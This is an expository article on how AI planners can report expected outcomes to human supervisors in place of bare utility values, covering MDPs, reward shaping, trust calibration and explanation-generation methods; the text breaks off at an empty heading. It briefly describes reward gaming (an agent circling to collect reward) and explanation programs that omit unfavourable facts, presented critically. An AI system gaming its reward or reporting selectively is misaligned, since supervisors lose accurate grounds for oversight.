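# Reporting an AI planner's expected outcomes in human terms instead of utility values

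## What does a planner compute, and what does its supervisor need to know?

An AI planner chooses a course of action by predicting the results of each option and comparing how much they are worth. Planners guide robots through buildings, recommend courses to university students and help people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. Many planners calculate a single number for each option, its expected utility, and choose the option with the highest number. A planner's supervisor, the person who approves, monitors or takes over from it, needs to know how long the job will take, what may go wrong and what the chosen plan gives up. An outcome report describes what the planner expects to happen, in terms the supervisor already uses.

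Two research fields bear on such reports. Explainable reinforcement learning tries to account for the behaviour of systems that have learned to act from rewards. Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from this field in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* and found no agreed way of classifying them. The second field, human factors, is the study of how people work with machines. Its researchers have studied trust in autopilots, factory controllers and similar equipment for several decades, and most of the vocabulary of trust comes from them.

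### States, actions, rewards and value

The standard mathematical model of a planner's task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four main parts:

- A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that nothing earlier matters for predicting what comes next.
- An action is something the planner can do in a state.
- Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each possible next state.
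- A reward is a number that the designer attaches to a state or action to mark how good or bad it is. Penalties are negative rewards.

*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) describes an MDP of this kind, built to advise undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. Each of its 21 actions is a pair of elective courses to take next term. The transition probabilities, which cover the grades a student is likely to get, came from the records of about 14,000 students. The MDP gives rewards for completing degree requirements.

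A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. In the course-advising case it would name two electives for any record a student might have at the start of a term. To compare policies, the planner works out the expected utility of each one, also called its value: the total of future rewards, averaged over everything that could happen and weighted by probability. For a policy π that starts in state *s*, the formula is

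$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step *t*, *R* is the reward, and 𝔼 is the probability-weighted average. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a short task with a definite end, the designer can set it to 1 so that every reward counts in full.

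The Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Once a planner has the Q-values for the best policy, it takes the action with the highest Q-value.

How a planner gets these numbers affects what it can report. A planner that holds the whole MDP can calculate values from the transition probabilities and rewards, and it can use the same model to calculate other quantities, such as the expected number of minutes. An agent trained by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, starts without the probabilities. After each action it tries, it moves that action's Q-value a little towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It may end up storing only Q-values, and nobody can recover minutes or collisions from those alone.

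### A delivery robot with two routes

In an invented example, a robot carries parcels through an office building. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) uses a similar mobile robot, which has to arrive soon without hitting obstacles or intruding on people. The parcel robot's state is its position, an action is a move to a neighbouring position, and the transition probabilities include the chance of bumping into something on the way. The designer gives the robot +100 for a delivery, −1 for each minute, −20 for each collision and −5 for each private office it crosses. Two routes lead from the mail room to the destination.

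| | Reward | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | +100 | certain | certain |
| Travel time | −1 per minute | 8 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Collision | −20 each | 10% risk | 2% risk |
| Private offices crossed | −5 each | 2 | 0 |
| Value | | 80 | 86.6 |

With a discount factor of 1 and at most one collision per trip, the values follow directly:

- Route A: 100 − 8 − (0.10 × 20) − (2 × 5) = 80
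- Route B: 100 − 13 − (0.02 × 20) − 0 = 86.6

These are also the Q-values of the two possible turns at the mail-room door, provided the robot stays on the route it starts. The robot therefore takes route B, which has the higher value. Route B's 86.6 is an average over many trips. Each trip scores either 87, without a collision, or 67, with one.

The designer's choice of rewards also sets how bad each outcome counts as relative to the others. Here, one collision counts as being as bad as twenty minutes of delay, and crossing an office as bad as five minutes. A supervisor may never have seen these trade-offs and might not agree with them.

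### Forms a report on route B could take

The same plan can reach the supervisor in at least five forms.

| Form | What the supervisor would read |
|---|---|
| Value | 86.6 |
| Probability of success | 98% chance of delivery without a collision |
| Amount per concern | 13 minutes, 0.02 expected collisions, no private offices |
| Sentence about events | The robot will go the longer way round, stay out of private offices and probably hit nothing. |
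| Label | Good |

The planner calculates the utility value directly, in whatever unit the designer's rewards use. Khan and colleagues observed that utility usually expresses a preference among states, not a tangible quantity such as money or time.

A probability of success depends on how success is defined. Both routes always end in delivery, so if success means delivery, both score 100% and the report gives no reason to prefer either. If success means delivery without a collision, route B scores 98% and route A 90%. If success also requires delivery within ten minutes, route A still scores 90%, but route B, which takes 13 minutes, scores zero.

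To report an amount for each concern, which Sukkerd and colleagues call a quality attribute, the planner has to keep each one in its own unit before adding them together. Time and collisions have obvious units, but intrusiveness has no standard unit, and a total of arbitrary intrusiveness points would mean little to anyone. Sukkerd's team therefore counts locations by how intrusive the robot is at each, so a report might describe it as non-intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

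Describing a plan in terms of events means choosing which events to mention, since even a short trip passes through many states. Labeling a route "good" requires a threshold, and a supervisor who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether route B barely met it.

### What the supervisor has to decide

How much of this information a supervisor needs depends on what they are about to do. The three main choices with a planner like the delivery robot are to approve the plan, change the goal, or take over. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of how autonomous systems can give their users grounds for trust, describes similar choices for the user of an unmanned ground vehicle, who may accept its plan, order a new one, or switch it off.

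To approve a plan, a supervisor must compare it with their own preferences. In their experiment, Sukkerd and colleagues tested understanding by asking participants to judge whether the robot's plan was the best available under a given set of preferences. A description of route B alone is not quite enough for that judgment, because a supervisor who reads "13 minutes, 2% risk, no offices" may find the route acceptable and still not know that an eight-minute route exists.

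To change the goal, a supervisor needs to know the penalties behind the choice. If the robot runs at night, when the private offices are empty, the penalty for crossing them has no purpose. Without it, route A is worth 90, more than route B's 86.6. An urgent parcel could also favor route A, which would come out ahead if the penalty per minute rose from 1 point to more than 2.32. A supervisor who sees only the two values cannot work out either fact, or even guess which penalty to adjust.

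A supervisor deciding whether to take over needs to compare the planner's ability with their own. A 2% collision risk is not a reason to steer the robot by hand if the supervisor hits a wall on 5% of trips. *Who Should I Trust* (2023) criticizes methods that teach people to doubt an AI system whenever its confidence is low, because the person's own chance of being right may be even lower. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a model by Gao and Lee in which an operator's preference for automation over manual control equals their trust in the automation minus their confidence in themselves.

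The supervisor also needs some idea of when the planner's predictions fail. The 2% for route B comes from the robot's map. If someone has stacked boxes in the corridor since the map was made, the real risk is higher, but every form of report in the table above will still give the old figure because they all use the same map. A supervisor who has seen the boxes has information that the planner's model lacks, and therefore a good reason to intervene.

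### Trust, reliance and calibration

The most widely used definitions of trust and reliance come from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, in the journal *Human Factors*. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the supervisor's behaviour towards the planner, whether accepting its plan, overriding it or taking control.

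Trust influences whether operators rely on a machine but does not determine it. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues found that people's trust ratings and behaviour generally rise together, but the strength of the link varies widely. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what supervisors did. The 2017 survey of autonomous systems argues that designers should try to calibrate behaviour, not trust. It cites an experiment in which feedback on performance raised people's reported trust, but their behaviour towards the system did not match it.

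Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts or relies on a planner and what the planner can do in the case at hand. Overtrust exceeds the planner's ability, and undertrust (Lee and See say "distrust") falls short of it. *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation* (2024) takes a precise definition from earlier work by Okamura, which compares a person's estimate of the system's chance of success with the true chance. Suppose one in ten trips by route A ends in a collision. A supervisor who puts the risk at one in a hundred overtrusts the robot and may send it off with a tray of glassware, while one who puts it at one in three undertrusts the robot and may carry the parcels by hand.

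The two errors lead to different failures, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or overreliance on automation, and disuse, or neglect of it. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

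A supervisor's average level of trust can be about right and still be of little use. Lee and See use "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of ability, and "specificity" for how closely it follows particular functions or moments. If the robot uses the two routes equally often, a supervisor who expects a collision on 6% of all trips is correct on average but will worry too much about route B and too little about route A. Outcome reports can help because they can differ from one plan to the next, unlike a general statement of reliability.

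Researchers disagree on what makes trust appropriate. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) defines trust as appropriate when a person's belief about the system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports a stricter condition from the automation literature, that the system's trustworthiness must also cause the trust. The stricter condition seems better for supervisors. Someone who assumes that every machine works nine times in ten will be right about route A by luck, and will be just as confident in a robot with a broken sensor.

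A report should therefore not aim for greater trust, because raising trust does harm in situations where the planner performs badly. Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) similarly describes the aim as people recognising when a system is reliable and adapting their reliance to it. This caution matters for reports because presentation alone can affect trust. Among the studies Lee and See collected, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. A well-written sentence about route A could also raise a supervisor's trust without reducing the 10% collision risk.

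## Why does a utility number tell a supervisor so little?

A robot that used Q-values to explain its actions might report that it went left because going left had a Q-value of −0.181. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) use this example in *Explainable robotic systems* to argue that Q-values are meaningful in terms of the reward function but not necessarily in terms of the task. That value could be the highest available, but someone with no training in machine learning cannot tell from it how the task is going, or even whether a negative value is bad. The delivery robot's value of 86.6 looks more encouraging but is just as hard to interpret.

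### Many numbers express the same choice

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences among uncertain prospects meet four conditions of consistency, some utility function describes them: the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Many functions will do. Multiplying every utility by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the preferences exactly as they were. Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation:

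$$U' = aU + b, \qquad a > 0$$

If the designer multiplies all the delivery robot's rewards by ten, route B is worth 866 and route A 800. If the designer instead subtracts 90 from the original totals, they are worth −3.4 and −10. The robot takes route B every time, so a supervisor can't learn anything from the size or sign of one number alone. Percentages don't help either, because route B's original value is 8% higher than route A's, but only 0.6% higher if the designer adds 1,000 points to both totals.

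Comparisons between differences in utility stay the same when all rewards are rescaled. Route B scores 6.6 points higher than route A, and each minute of delay subtracts 1 point, so route B's advantage is equivalent to 6.6 minutes of delay. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the advantage becomes 66 points and the penalty becomes 10 points per minute, which still gives 6.6 minutes. That figure would help a supervisor, but calculating it requires the penalty per minute, which the utility value does not include.

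The designer has to add the constant to the total for the whole trip. Changing the reward for each minute can change the robot's choice, because the routes take different times. If the designer subtracts 2 points for every minute, route A loses 16 points and route B loses 26. Route A is then worth 64 and route B 60.6, so the robot switches to route A.

Khan and colleagues wanted explanations to stay the same when a transformation of the rewards left the best policy unchanged, so that a designer who saw a new explanation would know the model had changed. Their proof that explanations stay the same when a constant is added to the rewards requires every plan to run for the same number of steps, as in their course-advising problem, where each plan lasts three terms. Even then, a utility value alone doesn't meet their requirement, because it changes whenever somebody rescales the rewards.

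### Bonuses for learning shift the values

An agent that receives points only on delivery may wander for a long time before it learns anything useful. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress, a practice known as reward shaping. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and adds the following bonus to every move from state *s* to state *s′*:

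$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With a discount factor of 1, these bonuses cancel along the route except for the potentials of the first and last states, because the robot gains each state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. The last state must have a potential of 0, so every route's value falls by the potential of its first state. If the mail room, where both routes start, has a potential of 50, route B's value falls from 86.6 to 36.6 and route A's from 80 to 30. The gap is still 6.6 points, so the robot still takes route B.

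Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* present the proof and the general result that a state's new value is its old value minus its potential. This result holds for any policy, with or without discounting. Klassen points out an extreme case in which the designer could set each state's potential equal to its best value. The new best value would then be 0 everywhere, which would make learning easy. Route B would be worth 0 and route A −6.6.

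Shaping can also make the value fall during a trip that is going well. Suppose a corner on route B has a potential of 70 because it is closer to the destination. The robot reaches it after six minutes, with seven minutes and all of the collision risk still ahead. Without shaping, its value there is 100 − 7 − 0.4 = 92.6, up from 86.6 at the start. With shaping, it is 22.6, down from 36.6. A supervisor watching the shaped value would see it drop by 14 points even though nothing had gone wrong with the delivery.

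Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that other kinds of added reward may lead to worse policies unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their work by describing all the reward transformations that preserve the best policies in a given task. A supervisor can therefore see quite different values from two robots that behave identically.

### What the total leaves out

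Very different plans can have the same value even when nobody has rescaled or shaped the rewards. Routes C and D below are new, invented examples. Route D runs past an open stairwell, and the designer has set a penalty of 10,000 points for falling down it.

| | Route B | Route C | Route D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 13 minutes | 8.4 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Collision risk | 2% | none | none |
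| Private offices crossed | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risk of falling down the stairs | none | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.6 |

Route C is more than four minutes faster than Route B and avoids all risk of a collision, but it disturbs somebody in a private office. A supervisor might have a firm preference between the two, but the utility value doesn't show this trade-off because the planner has added the points together. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and Mason, 2017) describes a form of learning that avoids this loss by keeping the reward as a list, with one entry for each objective.

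Sometimes information is missing even before the rewards are added up, because different outcomes have the same reward. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a small navigation task in which an agent has to cross a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. Both carry the same large penalty, so a supervisor cannot tell from a low value which of them the agent is likely to meet.

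Route D differs from the other routes in how widely its scores vary. On route B, 98% of trips score 87 and the rest score 67. On route D, 999 trips in every 1,000 score 96.6 and one scores about −9,900. The standard deviation, which measures how far trips typically fall from the average, is about 3 points for route B and over 300 for route D. Expected utility is only the average score, so it is 86.6 for both routes.

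A utility theorist would object that equal values mean the supervisor has no preference between the routes, with the danger already taken into account. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991), in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, note that utility theory can express aversion to risk, so a designer who finds route D too dangerous can raise the penalty for a fall. The objection is sound if somebody has measured the supervisor's attitude to risk, but a designer who settles on round figures such as −20 and −5 probably has not. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, a note for decision analysts, warns that even many of these specialists do not appreciate what such functions assume about how strongly people prefer one thing to another.

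Even a supervisor who did not mind which route the robot took would want to know about the stairwell, because route D, unlike route B, needs a barrier at the top of the stairs.

### How much and how soon

With a discount factor below 1, a low value may reflect a worse outcome or just a later one. At 0.99 per minute, a 100-point delivery that arrives after 13 minutes is worth about 88 points, the same as an 88% chance of an immediate delivery.

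The factor can also change which route the robot chooses. At 0.95 per minute, route A is worth at least 47 points and route B less than 42, so the robot would cross two private offices to arrive five minutes sooner. Few supervisors would guess that this setting was the cause, because it has no obvious connection to privacy.

Khan and colleagues interpret discounting as a chance that the whole task ends at each step, so a factor of 0.99 is equivalent to assuming a 1% chance per step. That is a reasonable prediction for some tasks. But designers also discount for computational convenience, and Khan and colleagues warn that explanations may then seem unintuitive. Their own explanations have this problem because they give the number of times the planner expects to reach a situation, and those counts are discounted too. With one-minute steps, a robot certain to deliver its parcel after 13 minutes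 would report about 0.88 deliveries, which most readers would take for a 12% chance of failure.

### The points belong to the designer

Designers use rewards to express a goal in numbers, and they can fail to do so correctly. Klassen quotes an account by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected a reward on part of every lap.

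The same mistake would ruin the delivery robot's planning. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each minute of movement towards the destination and deducts nothing for movement away from it. After the penalty for time, a minute forwards earns 2 points and a minute backwards loses 1. A robot that shuttled up and down the corridor for three hours before delivering its parcel would have a utility 90 points higher than one that went straight there. A supervisor who read that the robot was going to spend three hours in the corridor would spot the fault immediately.

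Smaller mismatches between the designer's priorities and the supervisor's are harder to notice. The designer may have set the penalty for crossing offices after a single complaint from a tenant, while the supervisor on duty cares mainly about getting medical samples to a laboratory on time. The supervisor could not detect this difference from the utility value.

### A number with nothing to compare it to

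Even a supervisor with perfect judgment would face all these problems. Real people have a further difficulty, which the behavioural scientist Christopher Hsee described in 1996 in his work on evaluability, meaning how easily a person can judge whether a figure is good or bad. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the undamaged dictionary offered more.

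People who saw only one music dictionary gave little weight to its number of entries, although this mattered more than a torn cover. Hsee's explanation was that a torn cover is easy to judge, but hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have.

A utility of 86.6 is at least as hard to judge as 20,000 entries. Comparing it with route A's 80 shows which route the planner ranks higher, but not whether the 6.6-point difference is trivial or decisive. Hsee's participants priced consumer goods, so applying his result to planners is an inference. If it holds, a supervisor who sees only the value will tend to judge the plan by something easier to assess, such as how smoothly the robot moves.

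### The problem in earlier expert systems

Researchers ran into these difficulties decades ago, when they built programs to advise doctors. Some of the first diagnostic programs used probability and decision theory, but many AI researchers soon abandoned that approach. According to Henrion and colleagues, they thought it was intractable and not expressive enough to capture the structure of human knowledge, and critics also said its reasoning was inherently hard to explain. This last criticism was serious because a 1981 study by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe had identified the ability to explain advice as a key to users accepting it.

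Human decision analysts, who advise businesses and governments on difficult choices, already knew this problem. Henrion and colleagues write that an analyst who simply presents the expected utility of each option and tells the client to choose the highest is unlikely to be effective. Clients gain more from understanding why one option beats another and which assumptions the result depends on, which the profession summed up in the slogan "insight not numbers".

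*A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice* (Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan, 1988) describes a program that tries to automate what a good analyst does. The program starts from a decision tree, a diagram of the available choices and their possible results. It looks for the differences in structure or in matching quantities that make one branch better than another, picks the most significant, and explains them in English without formulas, probabilities or utilities. For the delivery robot, it would leave out the 86.6 and cite the two private offices, which account for most of route B's advantage.

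Langlotz and colleagues suggested that clinicians might find such explanations more persuasive and acceptable, but a clinician can find an explanation persuasive without understanding the advice any better.

The same difficulty arose outside medicine and without formal utilities. Klein (1987), in *Explaining and Refining Decision-Theoretic Choices*, criticised JESQ, a program he had worked on at IBM that managed the disk space where computer jobs waited for printing. The designers gave each of its rules for taking action a low, medium or high priority. Choosing well meant weighing the space an action would free against the operator's convenience, the cost of materials, users' satisfaction and speed, but the designers had combined all of these into the priority. So the best justification JESQ could have given for an action was its priority.

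JESQ ran for most of a year and the operations staff liked it, but their managers had no basis for deciding whether its choices reflected the installation's goals. When Klein asked several operators to rank the same actions in the same situation, their rankings differed. He concluded that some of them must have ranked badly. They may also have had different priorities, in which case the single symbol hid a disagreement that the managers needed to settle. Klein proposed a system that would explain choices from an explicit model of preferences and let users correct the model when an explanation failed to convince them. Klein and Shortliffe later published a framework for such explanations in *A framework for explaining decision-theoretic advice* (1994).

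### What the numbers are good for

Klein also defended decision theory. Critics called its models too quantitative to explain, and he replied that they were unusually transparent, because their values and assumptions are explicit and anyone can find out where they fall short. His reply is convincing for a whole model with its weights and separate scores visible, but much less so for the total alone.

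The total is useful to engineers, who can see the whole model. Values are exact, and they are comparable within one model with fixed rewards. If route B's value drops from 86.6 to 79 after a map update, an engineer knows that the update matters and can trace the loss to its source. Wallis and Shortliffe's *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* lists four purposes of explanation in medical systems, and utility values serve the first well: finding errors during development. The other three are assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them to accept unexpected advice, and teaching them.

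Experts can also use an exact calculation to correct their intuitions. Henrion and colleagues describe a decision model for treating diseased apple trees. In one case, a fungicide was barely worth using by the model's calculation, which contradicted the expert's intuition. The analyst went through the discrepancy with him instead of adjusting the model to agree with him, and the expert changed his mind. A rule-based program for the same problem recommended treatment whenever a fungal infection was suspected, so it could not have shown that treatment might be barely worthwhile.

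The apple-tree model weighed the cost of treatment against the damage to the tree, quantities that an orchard owner already thinks about. A value can be clear when the reward measures only one familiar thing. In one of Klassen's examples, an agent crossing a grid loses 1 point per step, with no discounting, so a value of −25 means the agent will need 25 more steps on average. The delivery robot's value would be just as clear if the designer had counted only minutes. Once the designer adds a penalty for collisions or a bonus for progress, nobody can work out the minutes from the total.

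## How can a planner name the events it expects?

A supervisor who cannot interpret a total of 86.6 points may still understand a list of events, such as a delivered parcel or a crossed office. To write this list, a program must work out which situations the planner's choice will lead to, describe them in familiar words and decide which ones to leave out. Fairly few researchers have tried this. Saulières counted 31 works that explain an agent's action by its expected outcomes, and 54 that explain it by the features of the situation that influenced the agent.

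### Counting expected visits

Khan and colleagues begin by rewriting the value of a policy. They group together all the states that earn the same reward and calculate how many times the planner expects to be in each group. This count, the occupancy frequency, has the symbol λ. If group *i* has reward $r_i$, the value of policy π from the starting state is

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\sum_i \lambda_i\, r_i$$

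The total does not change, but each part now corresponds to a situation a person can describe. In the course-advising MDP, one group contains every state in which a student has completed six courses by the final term.

Each count then goes into a sentence template that names the action, the situation and the number of times the situation is likely to occur. If the count is at least twice that of the next best action, the sentence adds that it is higher than for any other action. If the count is the highest by a smaller margin, the sentence says it is as high as for any other action. Low counts get corresponding phrases, and in all other cases the sentence gives the number without a comparison.

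A planner may have many such counts, so the program looks for a minimal sufficient explanation: the smallest set of sentences that still proves the action best. For every situation it leaves out, it assumes the lowest possible reward, $r_{\min}$. An explanation *E* therefore has the utility

$$V_E=\sum_{i\in E}\lambda_i\, r_i+\sum_{j\notin E}\lambda_j\, r_{\min}$$

and it is sufficient if, for every other action *a*,

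$$V^{*}\ \ge\ V_E\ >\ Q^{*}(s_0,a)$$

where $V^{*}$ is the value of the best policy. If the chosen action still beats every rival when the program assumes the worst about everything omitted, the omitted facts cannot overturn the choice. The program ranks the situations by how much each would raise $V_E$, and adds them in that order until the inequality holds.

Suppose the delivery robot receives all its points at the end of a trip and can take only route A or route B. The lowest possible scores are then 0 for the delivery, −20 for a collision, −10 for crossing two offices and −13 for time. The calculation for route B follows.

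| Situation on route B | Expected count | Points if mentioned | Points if left out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel delivered | 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No collision | 0.98 | 0 | −19.6 | 19.6 |
| No private offices crossed | 1 | 0 | −10 | 10 |
| Collision | 0.02 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 13 minutes taken | 1 | −13 | −13 | 0 |

Route B scores −43 with nothing mentioned. Mentioning the delivery raises the score to 57, and also mentioning that there is no collision raises it to 76.6. This is still below route A's 80, so the program must also mention the private offices, which raises the score to 86.6 and completes the proof.

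The supervisor would therefore read about the delivery, the collision-free trip and the empty offices, but not about the 13 minutes, which are route B's disadvantage. Thirteen minutes is already the worst result for time, so leaving it out doesn't weaken the explanation. The same is true of the worst value of any reward, so a minimal explanation never names the worst outcomes directly. The supervisor learns about the collision risk only through the 0.98 figure for a collision-free trip. Because that is less than twice route A's 0.90, the sentence would describe it as being as high as for any other action, although route A is five times as likely to hit something.

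The explanations that Khan and colleagues generated were short. In the course-advising MDP, 134 of 182 starting states needed one sentence and the other 48 needed two. Their second example was an MDP for a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands. It had 19 possible sentences, and no explanation needed more than six. Explanations were longer when the best two actions were close in value. In the course-advising MDP, the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value where one sentence was enough, and 81% where two were needed.

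A short explanation can still be unclear. One handwashing explanation, meant for a caregiver, recommends doing nothing for now because this is likely to lead to clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and to no prompt about 12.71 times. A caregiver has no way of knowing that, with the MDP's discount factor of 0.95, 12.71 is roughly what the first 20 steps would add up to if none of them needed a prompt.

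The proof also assumes that the MDP's probabilities and rewards are correct. Khan, Poupart and Black acknowledge in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies* that their method cannot show that either is correct.

### Choosing the events that will persuade

In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes*, Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith object to Khan's approach because a mathematical proof may convince only people who understand probabilistic planning. They designed a program that picks the true statements most likely to persuade. It recommends one course at a time to students at the University of Kentucky and writes a paragraph of reasons using the planner's MDP and a database of 2,693 grades earned by 955 earlier students.

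The reasons from the MDP concern what the student could do next. Dodson and colleagues argue that people care much more about near rewards than a planner does, so the program looks only two courses ahead. For a recommended course X and each possible next course Y, the program calculates the expected utility of taking X now, Y next and the best courses after that. It repeats the calculation with every alternative in place of X and counts how many score higher. The next courses with the lowest counts become the main reasons for taking X.

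In their example, the program recommends a course in program design. No alternative scores higher if software engineering or discrete mathematics comes next, but one does if algorithms comes next. The student reads that program design is the best preparation for software engineering and discrete mathematics and will also prepare them for algorithms, but the text does not mention the higher-scoring alternative.

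The word "prepare" also overstates what the calculation shows. The expected utility of X followed by Y includes the points for the student's grade in X, so an easy course taken before software engineering could score well without teaching anything useful for it.

The database supplies a different kind of reason. In a made-up example from Dodson and colleagues, 47% of all students earn a good grade in program design, compared with 65% of those who did well in introductory programming and 67% of those who did well in Calculus II. A student who did well in either course would read that they are more likely to do well in program design. The program keeps only comparisons that show a higher chance of a good grade, so a student whose record points towards a poor grade gets no warning.

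These statistics raise the question of whether the report is faithful, meaning that it states what the planner computed and what drove its choice. The planner did not use the database when it chose program design, although its transition probabilities came from historical grades at the same university. The figures may be useful to a student as evidence supporting the advice, but they don't explain how the planner arrived at it.

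A separate file supplies readable phrases for the MDP's abbreviated names, so the student sees "Discrete Mathematics" instead of the variable name DM. Dodson and colleagues claim the method works across domains only where no reward is negative, because penalties and rewards can cancel out over the two steps and leave nothing to compare. This condition excludes the delivery robot. When the program cannot find a suitable reason, it reports only that the action leads to the greatest expected reward, which again explains the choice by its utility value.

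### Translating states into concepts

The course-advising programs could borrow their vocabulary from MDPs whose variables already referred to courses and grades. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may have only coordinates and rewards. van der Waa and colleagues therefore add a layer of translation, which works in four steps:

1. A set of classifiers converts each state into concepts. In their grid task, the classifiers recognise whether the agent is in a forest or next to a wall, a trap or the monster. The designer can train them while the agent is exploring.
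2. A second function takes those concepts and an action, and predicts outcomes such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap. The designer flags each outcome as good or bad.
3. A transition model simulates the policy for a chosen number of actions. If the real transition probabilities are unknown, a separate machine-learning model can estimate them. At each step the program takes the most probable next state, which produces a single path.
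4. The program translates the path into concepts and outcomes and puts them into a template. The result states which action the agent will mostly perform, which situations it will meet, and which good and bad outcomes will follow.

The same simulation can follow a course of action that the supervisor proposes instead, which makes comparison possible.

The method of van der Waa and colleagues can describe events that carry no reward. If the delivery robot was going to block a fire exit for two minutes and nobody had set a penalty for it, Khan's program could not report the blockage, because all its sentences come from the reward function. With van der Waa's method, a designer could train a classifier for fire exits without changing the robot's behaviour, but somebody would still have to think of fire exits in advance.

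This freedom also loosens the connection between the explanation and the agent's choice. The agent learns from the original states and rewards, not from the concepts, and the good and bad flags only affect how the outcomes appear in the text. A designer could flag crossing an office as bad even though the reward function doesn't penalize it, and the supervisor would wrongly conclude that the robot was trying to avoid offices.

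### A collision missing from route A

A single most probable path can leave out what a supervisor needs to know. Suppose all of route A's 10% collision risk lies at one blind corner. The robot gets round the corner safely nine times in ten, so the most probable next state is safe and the simulation continues from there. The supervisor would read that the robot will mostly move forward for eight minutes, pass two private offices and deliver the parcel. The report would be the same whether the risk at the corner was 1% or 49%.

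The function that predicts outcomes could still assign a 10% probability to a collision at the corner, but the template has no place for probabilities. The program would have to list the collision as if it were going to happen, or leave it out.

Small risks spread over a long trip are even easier to miss. Route A's 10% collision risk could also come from a risk of about 1.3% in each of its eight minutes. On a 60-minute round with the same risk per minute, the robot would be more likely than not to have at least one collision, but the most probable path would still contain no collisions.

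Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, criticise the method of van der Waa and colleagues because a single path may neglect much of what could happen when chance plays a large part. Van der Waa and colleagues do mention that a program could instead build a chain of possible states with their probabilities. A supervisor would then need a summary of the chain.

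Saulières describes one such summary, from earlier work with colleagues, which presents the best case, the worst case and the most probable case. For route A, the worst case would include the collision. But route D's worst case, a fall down the stairs with a 1-in-1,000 chance, would be alarming too, and the supervisor would need the probabilities to see that one danger is a hundred times as likely as the other.

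### Wrong labels and poor predictions

Classifier mistakes appear in the report. If a classifier mistakes a glass-walled office for part of the corridor, the robot may correctly go round it while the supervisor reads about a detour with no apparent purpose. False alarms are also more likely on longer routes. A classifier that wrongly detects an obstacle at 2% of positions would put at least one false obstacle into about 23% of reports on 13-position routes, assuming its errors are independent. A supervisor who saw that many false warnings would probably start to ignore the real ones.

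Errors in a transition model also accumulate, because each simulated step starts from the result of the one before. A model that predicts the next position correctly 99% of the time gets a whole 13-step path right about 88% of the time, and a 100-step path about 37% of the time. Ruggeri and colleagues cite these compounding errors as a reason to avoid step-by-step simulation in explanations. In addition, if the agent learned without a model, the simulation shows a separate program's predictions, which the agent never used to choose its actions.

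Some agents form an explicit plan before acting, and a program can read that plan. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) compared reading the plan with running the agent inside a learned model of its surroundings. Explicit planners' plans were much more informative about the future than the neuron activations of other kinds of agent. When the learned model was poor, predictions of the agent's actions lost less accuracy if they came from its plans than from simulation. The results for predicting events were mixed, which matters for outcome reports because a supervisor usually cares more about whether the robot will hit someone than about which way it will turn.

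### Why trained values are not enough

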